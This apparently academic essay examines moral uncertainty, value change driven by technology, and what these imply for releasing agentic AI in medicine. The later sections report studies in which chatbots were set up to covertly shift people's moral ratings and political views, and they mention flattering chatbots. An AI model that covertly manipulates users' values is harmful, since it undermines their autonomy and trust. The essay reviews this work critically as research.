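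The objection is weaker than he suggests, though it does not fail completely. In his example, 25 of the full lockdown's 31 points come from social justice, so the government could say that it acted mainly to protect the most vulnerable. Van de Poel allows someone who picks the option most likely to be permissible to cite the reasons given by the theories that favour it, and it is hard to see why a user of MEC could not do the same. But the government would also have to explain why liberty was outweighed. If the decision-maker had moved a tenth of their confidence from social justice to libertarianism, the option of no lockdown would have won by 31 points to 26. Citizens could fairly ask for a moral reason against liberty, and the fact that the decision-maker happened to have little confidence in libertarianism does not provide one.

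### Deliberating instead of calculating

Van de Poel traces these difficulties to two assumptions. One is that a decision-maker must first judge the options under each theory separately and add moral uncertainty at the end. The other is that only one theory can be right. He thinks theories may instead be complementary, each identifying reasons that matter. A decision-maker should then consider all these reasons together and look for a coherent judgment. One model is reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together.

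On this approach, decision-makers should take moral uncertainty into account from the beginning. It can be a reason to find out more before deciding, take extra precautions, look for options that nobody has considered, or make decisions that can be adjusted later. For example, a government unsure how to weigh liberty against the safety of the vulnerable might impose a lockdown that lapses after a month unless parliament renews it.

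Van de Poel also argues that confidence in theories doesn't capture all moral uncertainty. People may be unsure how to frame a problem. For example, they may not know whether it involves imposing a risk on others or affects anyone's autonomy. Defenders of MEC could treat each framing as part of a different theory. Van de Poel replies that the doubt is about which theories are relevant, not whether they are true.

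Van de Poel's idea of framing uncertainty comes closest to the account of disruption he had published with Nickel and Kudina. The connection is an inference, not his own claim, since his 2025 paper does not cite the 2022 one and starts from the narrow definition of moral uncertainty that the earlier paper had rejected. Someone unsure which idea of privacy applies to Google Glass is uncertain in both senses. The match is incomplete, because his framing uncertainty is mostly doubt about which available description fits, whereas in the earlier account people may have to invent one.

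The two papers also define success differently. By van de Poel's 2025 standard, a decision is justified relative to the decision-maker's own beliefs, so one official could reach a coherent judgment alone. In the 2022 account, inquiry ends the uncertainty only when the relevant group accepts the answer. A government could therefore justify its decision by the 2025 standard while the public was still just as perplexed.

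### Looking back from possible futures

Van de Poel suggests that deliberation might take the form of hypothetical retrospection, a method that Hansson (2007) proposed in *Hypothetical Retrospection* for decisions under risk. The decision-maker imagines several ways events could turn out and asks, from each of these futures, whether the decision was morally acceptable given what they knew at the time. Hansson's example is a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If there is never a fire, the owner can still defend the decision, because a fire had been possible. If there is one, the owner may regret not having bought a costly sprinkler system but still think it was right not to buy it, since a fire was unlikely and the money had other uses.

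Hansson tests an option by looking for the future in which it would be hardest to defend. Ideally, some option is acceptable from every future. If none is, he advises choosing the option that is least unacceptable when judged from the future where it is hardest to defend. This resembles maximin but takes probability into account, because each option is judged in retrospect partly by how likely its various outcomes were.

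Hansson argues that people should make these judgments by the values they hold now, because they are bound by those values and have no reason to apply values they merely expect to acquire. Van de Poel thinks this assumes moral certainty. He wants decision-makers to judge the outcomes by several moral theories or possible future value systems, and to try to avoid outcomes that are "unacceptable on any credible moral theory".

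The phrase is ambiguous, and neither reading settles van de Poel's own example. In his table of permissible options, social justice rules out no lockdown, and libertarianism rules out both kinds of lockdown. All three options fail if one credible theory is enough to rule an option out, but all three pass if every theory must rule it out, because each is permissible on at least one theory. Van de Poel foresees such results in a note. If nothing is acceptable, he suggests, one might decline to take the risk or, if a decision is unavoidable, choose the least unacceptable outcome, and formal decision methods might help with that choice. A government in a pandemic cannot decline, since doing nothing is also risky. To identify the least unacceptable outcome, it would have to compare the theories, which was the original difficulty. He acknowledges that he has not provided a "full-blown alternative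 approach".

For the idea of future value systems, van de Poel refers to Danaher's *Axiological Futurism*, which proposes a systematic study of how human values could change. Danaher wants to map the possibilities so that people can plan for them, but he does not claim that anyone can forecast future values. He thinks people can learn to understand an unfamiliar morality without sharing it, as historians and anthropologists do. *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022) sets out eight possible answers to the question of how much weight these possibilities should have today, without defending any of them as correct.

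A decision is especially hard to judge by future values when it will help to create those values. Suppose a government permits hospitals to share all health data. Thirty years later, people who have grown up with the practice may see nothing wrong with it. If the government had refused, people might find the practice appalling. Both policies may pass when judged by the values that would follow from them, because each would have produced a public that approved of it. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink had a similar reason for refusing to defer to future morals.

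Danaher recognizes the related problem that describing a possible morality may make it more or less likely. People who like the idea of a society without privacy can use it to argue for changes in the law, and those who dislike it can campaign against those changes. He replies that all studies of the future face this difficulty and that it is no reason to give them up. This is a reasonable defence of studying future values, but it does not address whether we should use them to judge a decision.

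One partial remedy would be to judge every outcome by the values of every future under consideration. The future with data sharing would then also be judged by the values people would hold without it, so a policy could no longer be approved simply because it had changed people's values in its favor. But these judgments would often conflict, and the decision-maker would again need some way to weigh them. Hansson avoids the problem by relying on present values, which works well enough when people know what those values imply, but they may not know this after a disruptive technology arrives.

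## What this means for deploying AI

Nickel and colleagues do not discuss AI in their 2022 paper. The closest they come is a remark about social media at the end. Any conclusion about AI drawn from their account is therefore an inference, though other writers have begun to apply similar ideas to AI.

In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) ask how medical morality might change if hospitals adopted agentic AI, meaning networks of AI agents that pursue complex goals with little supervision. They borrow an imaginary case of a woman with pelvic pain, in which separate agents handle her symptoms, scans, tissue samples, possible surgery, appointments and insurance. They cite the 2022 paper only briefly, as research on the pill. They organize their analysis around a classification by John Danaher and Henrik Sætra,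 which distinguishes technological changes in how people make decisions, relate to one another and perceive a situation.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, draws on the 2022 account more directly. Longo works on a Dutch project that develops human-supervised drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services, and takes from the account the idea that value change can disrupt by bringing immediate uncertainty, setting off collective inquiry, or settling quietly into new routines. For example, because a swarm never tires, emergency services may come to feel that they ought to be prepared at every moment.

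Calling a change in values disruptive when nobody felt unsure about it stretches the account. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel did say that a technology can be disruptive without much public controversy, but they had in mind people who were perplexed in private. People in an emergency service may slowly come to expect constant readiness without ever feeling unsure. On the account's main definition, the service's values would have changed without disruption.

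### Doctors, patients and regulators

In their 2022 paper, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel ask who became uncertain about each technology, about what, and when. Ranisch and Salloch don't ask these questions about agentic AI, but their article contains much of the material needed to answer them.

In the historical cases, the technology's users were the first to become uncertain. Both doctors and patients would use an agentic system, so it resembles the pill more than the ventilator, which patients could not request. A patient could consult a personal health agent at any hour and then get different advice from the doctor. The patient might know what each had advised, and even which was more often right, and still not know whether it was reasonable to overrule the doctor.

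Patients might also be unsure what they and the system owe each other. The agents need a lot of data, some of it from phones and wearable devices, so patients may end up trading privacy for better treatment. They may also have to accept that nobody is clearly responsible for a mistake. Ranisch and Salloch think that ordinary ideas of responsibility may be hard to apply to such a network, or may not fit it at all.

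Doctors would be unsure of their duties. If the agents came to diagnose better than people, a doctor might seem negligent for not using them, but using them would mean supervising something like a team of junior colleagues. If one doctor overrules the network and another defers to it, and both their patients die, it is not obvious which doctor deserves more blame. Regulators would have to certify systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, and perhaps decide when a patient must give consent if many small decisions pass between agents.

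Responsibility for what AI agents do may be less perplexing than it sounds. Hospitals already treat patients in large teams, and courts can hold a hospital liable when nobody can identify who was at fault. If people simply extended that practice to AI agents, they would change their routines without disruption. The history of brain death, in which further examinations could not settle whether a patient was dead, suggests a way to tell a change in routine from a disruption. If a complete log of what every agent did would let people agree on who was responsible, they lack only information; otherwise, they probably lack a concept needed to decide.

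Nobody can apply this test with much confidence before the system is in use. In the historical cases, uncertainty was first recorded up to several years after people gained access to the technology. Before launch, reviewers can measure error rates and bias and ask prospective users to imagine their choices, but they cannot observe uncertainty that people will feel only when they actually face those choices.

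Such a review can still find some moral problems. Ranisch and Salloch distinguish between changes that follow from a technology's features and changes that depend on how people use and interpret it. They suggest that a system too opaque for anyone to explain may be incompatible with informed consent, and a reviewer could see that from the design. But a reviewer couldn't see from the design how people will judge human error once machines make fewer mistakes. People might become less forgiving, or they might come to accept that both doctors and machines are fallible.

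### Change without perplexity

A hospital could respond to this by watching for uncertainty after launch. That would work only if people feel uncertain when their norms change, and Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel doubt that they always do. At the end of the 2022 paper, they suggest that social media may disrupt morality by bypassing uncertainty and inquiry. It divides people into groups whose members talk to each other but not to people in other groups. Each group has its own values and its own version of the facts, so the groups clash without searching for an answer together. The authors offer this as a possible interpretation and do not argue for it in detail.

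In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel (2025) explains how values can change in this way. He rejects the assumption that a society's values normally change when most of its members replace old values with new ones. In emergent value change, people form new values in a new setting without replacing any they held before. His example is Jones, a teenager in 1990s Sacramento, who discovers the internet and comes to value open access and playful company online. Jones has no old values to give up, because nothing earlier in his life was comparable. In differential value change, groups within a society change their values in different ways. Nickel's example is online polarization, where people with moderately different values drift further apart, apparently without noticing at first.

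In both examples the conflict comes late. Jones's values cause no trouble until people outside his circle have to deal with them, and polarized groups discover how much they disagree when they confront each other. Nickel also mentions surveillance software, which people increasingly accept at work but not at home. These two attitudes became hard to reconcile when people began working from home.

The same thing could happen with AI, although Nickel does not discuss it. Children who grow up with a health agent may come to expect an immediate and agreeable answer to every medical question. They would hardly have had an older idea of what a doctor is like to give up. Ranisch and Salloch worry that confident, flattering chatbots could pressure doctors to sound equally certain. A doctor who admits to not knowing might then look incompetent to a young patient and honest to an older one, even if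 neither patient had ever felt perplexed.

Nickel still thinks that individual experience matters. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s with racist and homophobic attitudes and cannot remember when he lost them. He concludes that social structure is the main explanation for such changes. Nickel replies that the adjustments may have been too ordinary to remember. He adds that uncertainty helps explain why some changes stall, as when people who have seen the effects of polarization cannot agree on whether to regulate the algorithms behind it.

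If this is right, uncertainty about social media was mostly delayed rather than avoided. That makes the case less of an exception to the 2022 account, but it also makes uncertainty less useful as an early warning. Nickel says that his categories still need empirical testing. Pleasants's example also shows that unnoticed change can be for the better, so a lack of perplexity doesn't in itself count against a new norm. The objection is that people had no chance to consider the norm before they were living by it.

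### Can chatbots change moral views unnoticed?

Two experiments from 2026 bear on whether AI could have such effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was about 23. Participants rated the immorality of short scenarios on a 9-point scale, such as one in which a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating. For another four scenarios, they talked to a neutral chatbot about non-moral matters. They gave new ratings immediately afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

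The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. The table gives the average ratings of those who completed the follow-up. Only 26 of them had scenarios on which the chatbot argued for strictness.

| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
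| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues write that the effects even strengthened over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

A more serious difficulty is that the effect may be regression to the mean. Except when the first rating was exactly 5, the chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to move that way by themselves. Someone who gives an unusually low rating, perhaps because of a passing mood, will probably give a higher one next time. The average rating in the neutral condition was stable, but this does not rule out regression, because high and low ratings could have moved towards each other and cancelled out. The persistence of the effect does not rule it out either, since regression does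 not wear off.

Teng and colleagues reply that additional analyses in a supplement ruled out regression to the mean. Regression to the mean also seems unlikely to explain all of the immediate rise from 3.19 to 4.44, because participants probably still remembered their first answers. They may have forgotten them two weeks later, so the evidence that the effect lasts depends more on the additional analyses.

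The title's reference to "moral values" is also rather broad, since the chatbot had a weak and inconsistent influence on how severely participants said they would punish the wrongdoer. Participants found both chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they were unaware of the manipulation. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. The ratings also don't show whether participants felt morally uncertain while changing their minds, which we would need to know to apply the 2022 account.

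In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a much larger experiment under more ordinary conditions. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Since chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

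The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. The participants in Hong Kong had to discuss each scenario, and the people assigned to the open conversation had to discuss policy. People encountered the covert arguments only if they happened to raise the subject. This suggests that hidden persuasion is weak when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. But people who ask a chatbot about a moral problem have raised the subject themselves, and may want to be told what to think, so they might be more like the Hong Kong participants. Teng and colleagues warn that small effects could accumulate among billions of users. In the larger experiment, eight weeks of covert argument added up to an effect of one percentage point, though only on a single policy.

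Neither study measures norm change across a society. A norm exists partly in what people expect of one another, and both studies recorded the answers of separate individuals. In both, the chatbot was also instructed to argue for something. But Jones came to value open access without anyone having to argue for it, and a health agent could change what patients expect of doctors just by always being available. Evidence that covert argument has little effect is therefore reassuring about propaganda, but it is weak evidence about norm changes that happen without argument.

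### Adjustable systems and staged release

If people can't foresee how their values will change, they can at least avoid building systems that suit only their present values. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, recommend three strategies for technology in general. Designers can make a product adaptable, like an app whose settings users can change, or flexible in use, like a thermostat that people can also adjust by hand. They can also make it "value robust", so that it remains good enough if people later rank or interpret the relevant values differently. This may imply that doctors and patients in a hospital should be able to change which decisions AI agents make alone.

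The group advises finding a robust design by choosing the option that scores best on average under several sets of values. But an average requires a common scale, an objection that van de Poel, a member of the group, later raised against maximizing expected choiceworthiness. A designer could avoid this problem by checking only whether a design is good enough under each set of values, just as hypothetical retrospection involves checking whether a decision is acceptable from each possible future. However, several designs might pass this test, or none might.

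Van Der Weij and colleagues also propose monitoring how values change throughout a product's life and redesigning it when necessary. They mention ValueMonitor, a tool that traces values in written texts even when the texts don't name them. One can infer from differential disruption that each group should be monitored separately, since a population's average could stay the same while older patients became more suspicious of AI advice and younger ones less so. Texts also underrepresent people who write little. Official records can be incomplete too. Longo observes that when operators use a drone system to sort disaster victims, the log may show that they approved a category but not how uncertain it was.

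Nickel's 2025 model also implies that if people don't notice their norms changing, asking whether they feel unsure is not enough. Someone would have to ask the same people the same questions over several years, such as whether a doctor should admit ignorance or who should answer for a mistake. The questions would have to start before the release, because afterwards people may not remember what they used to expect. A review before launch can record these first answers, though it cannot detect uncertainty that arises later.

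The sources support staged release more directly. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend small experiments because a large-scale introduction is risky and hard to reverse. Ranisch and Salloch want agentic AI to enter medicine gradually, with designs that hospitals can reverse or adapt, and they want patients to take part in its development. Van de Poel (2023) argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that introducing AI into society is an experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. Careful design can prevent harms that designers could have foreseen, but not those that nobody could have known about or that depend on choices people have yet to make. He therefore thinks we should ask whether it is acceptable to experiment with a technology, and create rules and institutions for doing so responsibly.

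Van de Poel focuses mainly on systems that adapt their behaviour after release. He proposes "meta-values" for them, which limit how a system may change rather than what it should do at a given moment. His candidates are reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency. For example, a system could store earlier versions of itself so that people can restore one and find out what went wrong. He wants designers to build these requirements in so firmly that the system cannot lose them as it changes. He leaves out fairness and the avoidance of harm because people's ideas of what is fair or harmful depend more on context and are more likely to change. This division is sensible if values do change, but it means that people cannot use the meta-values to tell when a system has changed for the worse. They would still have to judge that by their values at the time, which the system may have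 influenced.

Caution also has drawbacks. Ranisch and Salloch report hopes that AI agents will give doctors more time, offer patients advice at any hour and help them understand their own health. The people who find it hardest to see a doctor might lose most from a slow release. If a system is safe and effective, a hospital that withholds it until nobody feels uncertain about it will harm some patients to spare others that uncertainty.

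Being able to reverse an AI system also doesn't mean being able to reverse all its effects. Van de Poel says in a note that he requires only the system's own evolution to be reversible, because it would be unrealistic to require this of all the consequences of its use. A hospital could restore last year's software fairly easily, but it could not undo how its doctors and patients had changed in the meantime. Ranisch and Salloch cite a study of endoscopists as evidence that doctors may lose skills when they work with AI. Longo describes how early choices about which alerts an operator sees can become part of training and procedures that last for years. Withdrawing a system that people had come to rely on could itself leave them unsure what to expect from one another.

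Ranisch and Salloch recall David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma that people often cannot know a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then it may be too entrenched to change. Staged release eases the dilemma but does not remove it. A six-month trial might end before anyone became morally uncertain, while a five-year trial would give habits time to form. A small trial may also miss norms that develop only when nearly everyone uses a system. A hospital could keep some departments working without the agents, so that doctors there kept their skills and researchers had a comparison group. But patients in those departments would go without whatever the agents do better.
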